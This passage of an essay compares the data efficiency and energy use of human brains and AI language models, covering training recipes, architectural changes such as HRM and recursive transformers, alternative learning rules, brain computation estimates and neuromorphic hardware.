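Kotha and Liang got a bigger gain by treating both stages as one. They kept the learning rate high until the last tenth of training and trained on the new subject in that tenth, which had the same effect as using 2.8 to 9.9 times as many examples. Replaying general text and moving some of the examples to an earlier stage increased the gain by a further factor of 1.5 to 4.8. Together, these changes reduced the number of examples needed in each subject by a factor of 13 to 16, with the same total number of training steps.

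The methods that save the most data require developers to plan for the subject during pretraining, whereas a person can take up a new subject at forty. Only replaying general text works on a finished model. When Kotha and Liang did this with 8-billion-parameter models, web navigation improved by up to 4.5 percentage points and question answering in Basque by 2.

Kim and colleagues report a larger saving with a model that had already been trained. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on mathematics, and an ensemble of eight copies did better with 4 billion tokens than the original recipe did with 73 billion. That is a multiplier of 17.5, but the original recipe was easy to improve on. Smaller training batches alone produced about two fifths of the gain at 4 billion tokens. Four billion tokens is also far more than any mathematics student reads.

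### What the savings cost

These methods use much more computation than standard training. The largest q0 run processed 96 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 1.3 billion. For a model of the same size, that is 75 times the computation, or around 170 times counting the repeated layers. Much of this computation added very little, since going from 256 passes to 960 raised the multiplier only from 12 to 12.9.

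Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) studied how best to use a given amount of computation on 100 million tokens in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*. With earlier recipes, more computation eventually made the models worse, and the loss never fell below 3.35. Baron and colleagues increased the weight decay in step with the model's size and the number of passes, and added ensembles once single models stopped improving. They reached a loss of 3.27 with 10¹⁹ operations and just under 3.20 with ten times as many. On the Slowrun's scale, which uses the same web collection, these losses correspond to multipliers of about 5 and about 6.

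Byrnes considers such methods irrelevant to a comparison with people, who do not hear everything said in their childhood 960 times. He counts AlphaZero's self-play games for much the same reason.

Better recipes that essentially keep the transformer have therefore closed between 0.7 and 1.1 of the roughly five orders of magnitude in the headline gap for language. Most of the experiments were small, but that matters little for this comparison because a person's total token count is in the same range. If q0's multiplier held for a person's 267 million tokens, they would be worth about 3.4 billion tokens of ordinary training. GPT-3 had 500 billion, so the gap to GPT-3 would shrink from a factor of 1,900 to about 150. Multiplying q0's gain by the factor of about seven that larger models can save would count the same gain twice, since q0 and the ensembles already use models far too large for their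 text. Synthetic documents might add a further gain, but nobody has tested the combination.

The improved recipes also leave the shape of the learning curve almost unchanged. In the fits by Kim and colleagues, the baseline, the single regularized model and the ensemble all improve with more text at nearly the same rate, with exponents between 0.23 and 0.24. The recipes increase the value of every token by a constant factor, but they do not make later tokens more valuable than earlier ones. The toddlers in Frank's study, by contrast, gained more from later hours of speech than from earlier ones.

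## What changes of architecture have gained so far

A new architecture could multiply the value of every token of text by a constant, as better training recipes do. Or it could steepen the learning curve, so that its lead over older designs grows as developers add data or computation. A constant lead would close a fixed part of the gap between people and models, while a growing lead might eventually close all of it.

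### What each change to the transformer saved

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that training a language model to a given quality took 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the changes responsible. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time for an older one. For each version they retuned the learning rate and counted the operations needed to train it to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

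| Change | Computation saved |
|---|---|
| Normalization (keeping the numbers inside the network in a steady range) before each layer's work instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| The AdamW optimizer, which adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| A newer way of representing the positions of words | 1.44 times |
| A newer function inside the feedforward layers | 1.17 times |
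| A different schedule for the learning rate | less than 1.05 times |

The changes also saved less computation together than expected from their separate savings. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with the old normalization, position method, feedforward function and schedule. If the separate savings multiplied, the modern version should have needed 3.55 times less computation, but it needed only 1.33 times less. When they also included the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the predicted saving was 21.7-fold and the measured one 7.9-fold. They explain that an old component works worse in a modern network than it did in its original one, which makes its replacement look more valuable than it was.

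The figure of 1.33 is imprecise, because it comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, and individual training runs gave 2.7. Other estimates are also modest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on combinations of published recipes and public text collections from different years and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations per model, the 2025 recipes reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 compared with those of 2019, and the newer text reduced it by a factor of 12. They add that the recipes may have mattered more by making enormous training runs possible, which their small experiments could not measure.

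Byrnes reaches a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks the gains from better learning algorithms are the transformer itself and perhaps a further tenfold improvement in efficiency since 2018. As a check, he uses nanochat, a small open project by Karpathy that matched GPT-2 on a set of tests for $73, compared with the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving is the product of factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 8 for better training text, 2.5 for code that uses the hardware better, and 5 for the learning algorithm.

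Byrnes does not see these small gains as evidence against an undiscovered algorithm. He thinks engineers soon get close to the best one kind of system can do, and that large gains come from switching to another kind. The record is consistent with this view but contains only one such switch, from LSTMs to transformers.

### An advantage that grows with computation

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps only a running summary of it, so it cannot look back at earlier tokens as a transformer can. To see how the difference depends on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They fitted this curve to the best loss that each design reached with a given amount of computation:

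*L* = 1.9 + *A* / *C*^*a*

*C* is the number of operations, 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid, and *a* is the slope. The slope was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The changes made to transformers since 2017 therefore hardly affected the slope, but the switch from LSTMs to transformers increased it.

The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. With these slopes, the transformer's advantage almost doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times.

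Extrapolating beyond the experiments is risky. At 2023 budgets, the extrapolated saving from all the changes together is a factor of 3,360, but changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter in either direction gives anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, points out that the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of those budgets. Engineers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

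A small test can easily miss an advantage of this kind. If the fitted curves held at very small budgets, they would cross at about 10¹³ operations, which a modern graphics card can perform in about a second. Below that point the LSTM would be better, and somewhat above it the transformer's lead would be so small that a badly chosen learning rate could hide it. A test at a single budget also gives only one ratio, so it cannot show whether the advantage grows with the budget.

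Larger computing budgets make such a discovery much easier. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that if nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a bad implementation would now obviously beat an LSTM. Forethought suspects that the advantage of mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their smaller networks for each token, also grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed, based on earlier work, that this design saves a constant factor of two in compute, but two studies that Forethought cites found that the saving grows with scale. One estimated a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ operations and the other a factor of 7 at 10²², so the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

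A new design's failure in a small test is therefore weak evidence against it. An architecture that would win with a thousand times more computation may have lost in contests such as BabyLM. This leaves more room for undiscovered architectures, but it also means that finding them takes a lot of computation.

### How much text the transformer saved

All these savings are in computation, and a design can save computation by needing less text, fewer parameters, or both to reach the same loss. In the scaling law with separate terms for size and data, the slope for computation is αβ/(α + β), where α is the slope for size and β the slope for data. LSTMs could therefore have a lower slope for computation than transformers just because they gain less from extra parameters, even if they gain as much from extra text.

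Early work found that changing the architecture changed the level of the curve of loss against training data, but not its slope. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, on up to 40 percent of a billion-word collection. In both, the loss fell in proportion to the amount of text raised to the power −0.066. At that slope, doubling the text lowers the loss by about 4 percent, and a network whose loss is 1.5 percent higher than another's needs about 25 percent more text to catch up. However, both networks read text token by token, and neither was a transformer.

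The closest thing to a measurement of the transformer's data gain comes from machine translation. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained systems to translate English into German from up to 512 million pairs of sentences. In one system, a transformer both read the English and wrote the German. In another, a transformer read the English and an LSTM wrote the German. Both had about 300 million parameters. The same formula fitted both:

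*L* = *K* × (1/*D* + *c*)^0.285

*D* is the number of sentence pairs in millions, *K* sets the level of the curve, and *c* reflects the limited size of the network. *K* was 1.969 for the full transformer and 2.011 for the version with the LSTM. When data is scarce, 1/*D* is much larger than *c*, so the LSTM version needs

(2.011 / 1.969)^(1/0.285) ≈ 1.08

times as much data to match the transformer. With plentiful data, *c* matters more, and the LSTM version levels off at a higher loss that no amount of extra text can remove.

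Eight percent probably understates the difference, because both systems used a transformer to read the text. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough estimate for language modelling. If both designs do best with a similar number of tokens per parameter, computation grows with the square of the amount of text. The 7.9-fold and 77-fold savings in computation then correspond to using about a third and a ninth as much text, with models smaller by the same factors. A direct test would train well-tuned versions of both designs on the same limited text, each at its best size, but nobody seems to have published one using about as much language as a child encounters growing up.

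Even a ninefold saving would be smaller than q0's saving with 100 million tokens, which came mostly from training transformers differently. The largest architectural advance in language modelling of the past decade therefore probably closed less than one order of magnitude of a gap of about five orders. It also didn't make models speed up as the toddlers in Frank's study did.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

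Some engineers have borrowed architectural ideas from the brain. In 2025 Sapient Intelligence introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, which connects a fast module that handles details to a slow one that updates the overall plan. This design imitates brain areas that work at different speeds. With only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training puzzles, HRM solved 41 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in the first ARC benchmark.

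ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed that HRM performed well for its size. It solved 32 percent of a hidden set, but only 2 percent of the harder ARC-AGI-2. The team then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer came within about five points of HRM without any tuning, although HRM used more computation.

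An outer loop that feeds the model's draft answer back in for another attempt helped much more. Going from one attempt to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 attempts scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single attempt, even when both had only one attempt in the test.

This loop is also part of the architecture, since it connects the network's output to its input. Architecture therefore contributed a lot, but mainly through a general kind of feedback that also works with a plain transformer. The part copied from the brain contributed little. ARC Prize later gave its top paper award to the Tiny Recursive Model, which replaces HRM's two modules with a single network of about 7 million parameters. It solved about 45 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8 percent of ARC-AGI-2.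 Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, attribute part of this performance to something outside the architecture, a vote among the model's answers to many altered copies of each puzzle.

HRM's use of data is less remarkable than the figure of 1,000 puzzles suggests. Its makers rotated, flipped and recoloured each puzzle to produce up to 1,000 versions. This taught the model that direction and colour usually do not affect the rule, an assumption people already bring to the puzzles. The training puzzles also included the solved examples from the test puzzles, though not the test answers. When ARC Prize trained HRM on those examples alone, it still scored 31 percent. HRM needed a label for each puzzle to determine which rule to apply, so unlike a person, it could not attempt a puzzle it had not trained on.

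### HRM applied to language

In May 2026 the company applied the design to text in *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It trained a model with a billion parameters on 40 billion different tokens, repeating some of them. Training took 46 hours on 16 graphics processors and cost about $1,500. For each prediction, the fast module runs three times and the slow one once, and then the cycle repeats. The model scored 60.7 percent on MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, and 84.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Llama 3.2 3B, with three times as many parameters and 9 trillion training tokens, scored 58.0 and 77.7 percent.

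But HRM-Text differed from Llama in much more than its wiring. It trained only on questions or instructions paired with answers, and it learned to predict only the answers. Its attention layers could process each question in both directions instead of only left to right. Wang and colleagues tested these changes separately, using the same amount of computation each time.

| Model with a billion parameters | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH (competition problems) |
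|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that predicts questions and answers | 40.6 | 48.4 | 35.4 |
| Transformer that predicts only answers | 47.7 | 69.8 | 47.0 |
| Transformer that predicts only answers and reads questions in both directions | 53.2 | 75.1 | 48.4 |
| HRM with both of these changes | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 |
| HRM that predicts questions and answers, without either change | 43.7 | 66.2 | 44.3 |

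The two-speed wiring accounts for between a quarter and two fifths of the improvement from the first row to the fourth on each test. Its contribution depends on the other two changes, since it added 7.6 points on MMLU with them but only 3.1 without them. Reading in both directions is also partly a change in wiring, because it changes which tokens can influence each other.

The third row shows an ordinary transformer with a billion parameters, trained on the same 40 billion tokens. It scored about the same as Llama 3.2 3B on MATH (48.4 against 48.0) and only slightly lower on GSM8K. So most of the apparent hundredfold reduction in training text came from the choice of text and objective, not from HRM.

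The training text was very different from what a child learns from. Larger language models had written many of the worked answers, and the count of 40 billion tokens leaves out the trillions that those models had learned from. One of the main sources, FLAN, turns existing question collections into instructions and includes training questions from several of the tests that the researchers used. Wang and colleagues looked for copies of the test questions and found little sign that these had raised the scores, but practice on the same kinds of question would still help a small model a lot. Forty billion tokens is also 150 times what a person encounters, by Patel's estimate.

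The few points HRM adds on each test are still a real gain from architecture. But Wang and colleagues trained all the models on the same text, so they didn't measure how much less text HRM would need to match the other models' scores.

### Running the same layers again

HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model and the q0 models all pass information through the same layers several times. This adds computation for each token without adding parameters, which could help when there is too little text to train a larger network properly.

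Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, tested the idea on its own with 10 million and 100 million words, using the BabyLM limit of ten passes through the text. Their recursive transformer applies a single layer 16 or 24 times. They trained ordinary transformers of many sizes and compared the recursive one with the best of them, averaging the scores over three tests: grammar, everyday properties of things, and predicting the last word of a passage.

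Trained on 10 million words, the recursive model scored 45.8 and the best ordinary one 45.1. With 100 million words, the scores were 63.9 and 63.5, although the recursive model had a third as many parameters. An ordinary model gained about 18 points from the tenfold increase in text. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the amount of text, the recursive design helped as much as about 10 percent more text would on average, and about 25 percent more on the grammar test.

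A simpler change mattered more in the small model. A language model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and in a small network these lists can take up most of the parameters. Gülbahar and colleagues used shorter lists and added a small layer that expanded them to full length. In the recursive model trained on 10 million words, removing this change lowered the average score by 1.3 points, more than the 0.7-point gap between the recursive model and the best ordinary one. The score peaked when the recursive model applied its layer 16 times, and declined slightly with more repetition.

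The extra computation alone does not explain the gain, because ordinary transformers scored lower when the researchers trained them for more passes to match the number of operations. Recursive wiring let a model benefit from computation that it would otherwise have wasted. The gain could grow, since the largest recursive models were still smaller than the best size and the researchers did little tuning, but it would have to grow enormously to narrow the gap with people much.

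### Learning rules other than backpropagation

Every network in these comparisons learned by backpropagation, which the brain probably does not use in its standard form. Backpropagation sends errors backwards through the same connection strengths that carried the signal forwards. Synapses carry signals mainly in one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections whose strengths matched those of the first. It would also have to remember what every cell did until the error arrived. To learn from a spoken sentence, it would have to store its activity from moment to moment and then go through it in reverse. Francis Crick raised objections of this kind in 1989.

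Researchers have since found ways around some of these problems. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn even if errors travel back through fixed random connections, because the forward connections gradually adjust to them. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this and similar methods did well on handwritten digits but much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In 2019 Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet by letting the backward connections learn to mirror the forward ones. These methods make it more plausible that the brain does something like backpropagation. But they only approximate the adjustments that backpropagation calculates exactly, so there is little reason to expect them to learn from less data.

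Predictive coding differs more from backpropagation. Each layer tries to predict the activity of the next, and the network as a whole tries to reduce its total prediction error:

*E* = ½ Σₗ ‖*x*ₗ − *W*ₗ *f*(*x*ₗ₋₁)‖²

Here *x*ₗ is the activity of layer *l*, *W*ₗ holds the strengths of the connections into it, and *f* is the function each unit applies. During learning, the network holds the input and the correct output fixed. It first adjusts the activity of the layers in between until *E* stops falling, and only then changes the connections to reduce the remaining error. The change to each connection depends only on the activity and error of the units it joins.

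Yuhang Song and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, call this order of events prospective configuration. They illustrate it with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear has an injured ear and hears nothing, but still smells the fish. Backpropagation would weaken the connections that both expectations share, so the bear would also expect less of a smell the next time it saw the river. With prospective configuration, the network first settles into a state that matches what happened, silence together with the smell of fish. It then changes its connections in a way that preserves the expectation of a smell.

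A network with less of this interference should need less retraining on what it already knows. Song and colleagues tested this in small networks, mainly with small images of clothing. Prospective configuration did better than backpropagation when examples arrived one at a time, when each category had few examples, and when the network had to alternate between tasks. It also did better on simple control problems such as balancing a pole. These results are a partial exception to Gwern's claim that biologically plausible rules at best equal backpropagation.

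The advantage is greatest when experience arrives in order and only once, which animals cannot avoid but engineers often can. A developer with stored text can shuffle it, average over many examples before each change to the model, and repeat old material, all of which reduce interference. The method might therefore help more with Patel's problem of learning on the job, where experience does arrive this way, than with pretraining.

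Attempts to scale predictive coding have had mixed results. Luca Pinchetti and colleagues found in 2024 that it matched backpropagation in moderately deep networks on small photographs, but did worse as they added layers. In 2025 Francesco Innocenti and colleagues used it to train networks with more than 100 layers, though only on simple classification tasks. Nobody appears to have trained a competitive language model this way. Settling the network's activity takes many steps for every example. This is slow on ordinary chips, but might not be in a brain, where all the cells adjust at once. The transformer's advantage was also small when little compute was used, so these results do not rule out a larger gain at scale. However, settling takes so much compute that this would be expensive to check.

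## The brain's energy use and what it shows

Premise 1 of the argument from the brain is about energy as well as data. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), an adult's brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight but uses 20 percent of the body's energy, and an infant's brain uses close to 50 percent. A brain running on 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which an average American household uses in four months.

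### Growing up and training a model

The largest training run with a published energy estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 310 million kilowatt-hours. Epoch started from 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which draw at most 700 watts each and about three quarters of that on average. It then multiplied the chips' energy use by 2.03 to include other computing equipment and by 1.2 to include cooling and power conversion. The total is quite uncertain because the number of chip-hours is based on vague public statements by xAI.

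On these figures, training Grok 4 used as much energy as 88,000 brains use while growing up. The comparison slightly favours the brain, because it includes the data centre's cooling but not the heart and lungs that keep a brain alive. Counting the whole body, which uses about 100 watts, lowers the ratio to 18,000. But Epoch's figure leaves out failed experiments and test models. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that final training runs account for less than a quarter of the computation that OpenAI and two Chinese developers use for research and development.

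Newer models do not necessarily use more energy to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10²⁶, and *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this includes reinforcement learning. At Grok 4's energy per operation, 10²⁶ operations would take 62 million kilowatt-hours, or 18,000 brains' worth. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions. An earlier outside estimate, in a discussion of *My picture of the present in AI*, put one of them, Claude Mythos, at about 10²⁷ operations. It assumed three months on a 300-megawatt cluster, which would use about 650 million kilowatt-hours.

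### The energy of an answer

The gap nearly disappears when a trained model answers a question. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in 108 seconds, so a person who takes longer than that to answer uses more energy than the chatbot.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim in The Transmitter that a live conversation with a chatbot takes at least 100 times as much power as a brain. At 0.6 watt-hours a reply, someone would have to receive a reply every second to use that much power, about 2,000 watts. That figure seems to be the power of a whole array of processors, which normally serves many people at once. The claim may be closer to the truth for AI agents, which read and generate more than chatbots and use much more energy, though Ostrovsky gives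 no figure for them.

A developer can also copy a trained model, because a program can read every parameter from digital storage and write it to another machine. Nobody can do that with synapses, so every person has to learn separately. ChatGPT had roughly a billion users in June 2026. If a model that took as much energy to train as Grok 4 had that many users, each user's share of the training energy would be 0.3 kilowatt-hours, or about what one brain uses in 15 hours. That share is small because copies of one trained model serve all the users, so it is not evidence that the model learns efficiently.

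### How many operations the brain performs

A better learning algorithm could lower the energy needed for training by reducing the number of operations. It would not by itself make each operation cheaper. The energy ratio is therefore the product of two others:

energy ratio = ratio of operations × ratio of energy per operation

Calculating them requires knowing how much computation a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The method he trusts most counts the signals that cross synapses. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and its cells fire between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, so the synapses carry between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals a second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations, the total is between 10¹³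 and 10¹⁷ operations a second.

To check his range, Carlsmith took the computation that artificial networks need to do roughly what the visual cortex does and scaled it up to the whole brain. He saw the result as weak evidence that the range is not much too low. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10 percent. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

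If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 6 × 10²³ in 20 years. Grok 4's training took about 800 times as many. The training performed about 450 billion operations per joule, whereas the brain would perform 50 trillion, or about 110 times as many. Multiplying 800 by 110 gives the 88,000-fold difference in energy use.

The table repeats the calculation for other estimates. The third and fourth columns show how many times more operations the model used than the brain, and the last shows how many times more energy Grok 4's training used per operation.

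| Brain's operations a second | Brain's total in 20 years | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ operations) | Model trained with 10²⁶ operations | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6 × 10²¹ | 79,000 | 16,000 | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | 790 | 160 | 110 |
| 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 8 | 1.6 | 11,000 |
| 10²¹ | 6 × 10²⁹ | 1/1,300 | 1/6,300 | 110 million |

The brain's 20-watt power use is compatible with either an enormous undiscovered improvement in learning or hardly any, depending on how much computation the brain does. If it performs only 10¹³ operations a second, it uses at least as much energy per operation as a data centre, and a better algorithm could close nearly the whole energy gap. If it performs 10¹⁷, the gap comes almost entirely from the brain's more efficient hardware, and an algorithm as good as the brain's would cut energy use by a factor of eight at most. Carlsmith considers both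 figures plausible.

The number of operations is also a poor measure of learning efficiency unless both learners end up with the same skills. Grok 4 knows far more chemistry and law than a twenty-year-old but is worse at learning on the job. The brain uses many of its operations for balance, breathing and other tasks that no language model has to do.

### Few words, many operations

On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain uses far more computation per token than language models do. At six operations per parameter, Llama 3 70B used 4.2 × 10¹¹ operations per training token. A person's brain that performs 6 × 10²³ operations while taking in Patel's 267 million tokens uses 2.4 × 10¹⁵ per token, 5,600 times as many. Most of those operations serve sight and movement, but even if only one in a hundred involves language, the brain still uses 56 times as many per token as Llama did.

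This suggests that the brain may need less data partly because it uses more computation, as q0 does. It could perform the extra operations because each one uses so little energy. At Carlsmith's lowest estimate, however, the brain's lead in operations per token is only a factor of 56, and it disappears if only one percent of the brain's operations go to language.

Recent progress has shrunk the gap in operations further. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the start-up's model matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about 50 times fewer operations. That is about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, around half of what GPT-3's pretraining took and a quarter of the brain's 20-year total on the central estimate. The comparison measures how well the models predict new code, research papers and worked mathematics. The reduction ranges from 15 times against Nvidia's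 Nemotron 3 Ultra to 127 times against DeepSeek's model, both on mathematics.

So a computer may already be able to learn to predict text as well as a good open model of 2026 with fewer operations than a brain performs while a person grows up. Predicting text is only part of what a twenty-year-old can do, and developers add reinforcement learning afterwards. But a fiftyfold saving shows how inefficient the earlier training methods were. It also weakens any argument that treats the number of operations in a particular training run as the number artificial networks need.

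### Why each operation costs the brain so little

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. That is twice Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, at 35 times the power. At full speed, the chip performs 2.8 trillion operations per joule, six times what Grok 4's training achieved. The training figure is lower because chips rarely run at full speed and the rest of the data centre uses electricity too. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI chips of this kind account for about 40 percent of a data centre's power.

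Much of a chip's energy goes into moving numbers. An ordinary processor keeps parameters in separate memory and has to fetch them before it can calculate. Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated in 2014 that fetching a 32-bit number from main memory took 640 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while multiplying two such numbers took under 4. The brain doesn't have to fetch a synapse's strength, because the synapse stores it in the same place where it affects the signal. Data centres save energy by fetching each parameter once and using it for many users' requests, which is one reason a chatbot's reply takes so little energy.

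Brain cells also rarely send spikes, the brief electrical pulses that carry signals to other cells. Cells in the cortex average about 0.1 spikes a second, according to The Transmitter's column, and most of a cell's energy use rises in proportion to how often it fires. A standard transformer, by contrast, uses all its parameters to process every token. Mixture-of-experts models are slightly more like the brain because they use only some of their parameters for each token.

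The brain's signals use little energy because they are weak and slow. A spike is a change of about a tenth of a volt, while transistors in a modern chip switch at around 0.7 volts. The energy needed to charge a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage alone cuts the energy by a factor of about 50. Nerve cells also fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip runs at billions of cycles a second, and moving charge slowly wastes less energy as heat.

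Low voltages make errors more likely, and brains tolerate many errors. Up to 90 percent of spikes fail to release any transmitter at a given synapse. A digital chip uses a lot of energy to keep every 0 distinct from every 1, because a single wrong bit can crash a program. A learning method that tolerated noisy hardware could run on signals that take less energy. The choice of algorithm can therefore affect the energy per operation, so the two ratios in the calculation are not completely independent.

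But none of these savings requires an unknown way of learning. Ordinary engineering has been reducing the energy per operation for decades, and Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware is improving by roughly 40 percent a year. At that rate, a 110-fold improvement would take about 14 years.

### Computing, communicating and growing

The brain does not spend most of its energy on calculation either. In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (2021), Levy and Calvert audited the energy use of the human cortex. They define computation as the work a neuron does to combine its inputs until it fires, which takes 2,000 to 2,500 incoming signals. This work uses 0.1 watts across the whole cortex, while sending the resulting spikes over long distances uses 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much.

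Brains and data centres both use more energy to move information than to process it. This makes "energy per operation" a rather artificial measure for the brain, since the energy used depends largely on how far signals travel. A chip that combined inputs the way neurons do, but still moved data as far to and from memory as today's chips do, would save little energy.

Levy and Calvert also attribute 27 percent of the cortex's power to growing synapses. In *Brain power*, a commentary on their work, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian takes this to mean that more than a quarter of the energy needed to run a brain supports continued learning. Children's brains may use even more energy for learning. Jamadar (2025) writes that the brain's share of the body's basic energy needs reaches up to half at its peak in early childhood, to support the remodelling that growth and learning require. If only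 about a quarter of the 3,500 kilowatt-hours goes into changing the brain, the energy gap for learning alone is wider. But a network also has to process its training text before it can learn from it, so the full 3,500 is probably the better figure to compare with a training run.

Physics sets a floor under all of this. By a principle that Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, erasing one bit of information releases at least

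*k* × *T* × ln 2

joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts could pay for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every arithmetic operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations than that. This is the main reason Carlsmith doubts that matching it would take more than about 10²¹ a second, though he does not consider the argument airtight.

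The brain is far from the physical limit of energy efficiency. Levy and Calvert find that a neuron's computation is about 10⁸ times less efficient than the physical ideal. For each 8-bit operation, an H100 at full speed uses about 10⁸ times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit. The two figures measure different things, and an 8-bit multiplication erases many bits, but they leave no reason to think that the brain has reached a physical optimum that chips cannot match.

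### Chips modelled on the brain

Neuromorphic chips imitate some of the brain's physical features. Most place memory next to the circuits that use it and compute only when a signal arrives. They suit spiking networks, whose units send only occasional pulses.

The gains in language models have been uneven. Steven Abreu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2, Intel's neuromorphic research chip. In preliminary tests, it produced text up to three times as fast as transformer models on a small graphics processor, using about half the energy. That is useful for a battery-powered device but much smaller than a factor of 110.

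SpikingBrain, from Yuqi Pan and colleagues (2025), is much larger. They converted a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an ordinary transformer, into a spiking model and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens, after which it recovered roughly 90 percent of the original's performance. About 69 percent of its possible signals stayed silent. They calculated that its multiplications would take about 98 percent less energy than 16-bit ones. This is a forecast for suitable hardware, since they ran the model on conventional graphics processors, and it leaves out the energy used to move data.

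The biggest measured energy saving comes from a chip that does not use spikes. IBM's NorthPole keeps a model's parameters in memory spread among its processing units. In 2024 IBM ran a 3-billion-parameter language model on 16 NorthPole cards, which together drew 672 watts and produced 28,356 tokens a second. In IBM's comparison, NorthPole produced 73 times as many tokens per joule as graphics processors set to respond as fast as they could. Graphics processors are much more efficient when they can handle requests in large batches and users can wait slightly longer, so the saving would be smaller in a busy data centre.

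Abreu's, Pan's and IBM's systems all save energy when running a model already trained on conventional hardware, but they do not learn from less text than other models. This is good evidence that engineers can copy some of the brain's energy efficiency without knowing anything about how it learns. Training on such chips is harder, partly because backpropagation has to store the network's activity, which fills the small memories that make the chips efficient.

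### Evolution was short of energy

Brains and data centres also developed under very different pressures. In an interview with Richardson (2019), the zoologist Simon Laughlin says that processing and sending information by electrical signals takes a lot of the body's energy. The brain's twenty watts amount to about 400 kilocalories a day. An ancestor whose brain needed twice as much would have had to find another 400 every day, even in years when food was scarce. Natural selection would have favoured slow signals and silent cells because they save energy, even if they did nothing for learning.

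AI developers have much weaker reasons to save electricity. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. At its assumed price of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would have cost $25 million to $62 million, or 5 to 13 percent of the total. Most of the rest pays for hardware, so a developer is usually better off running expensive chips fast than buying more of them and running them slowly. One would expect a large energy gap at these prices, whether or not the brain has a better algorithm.

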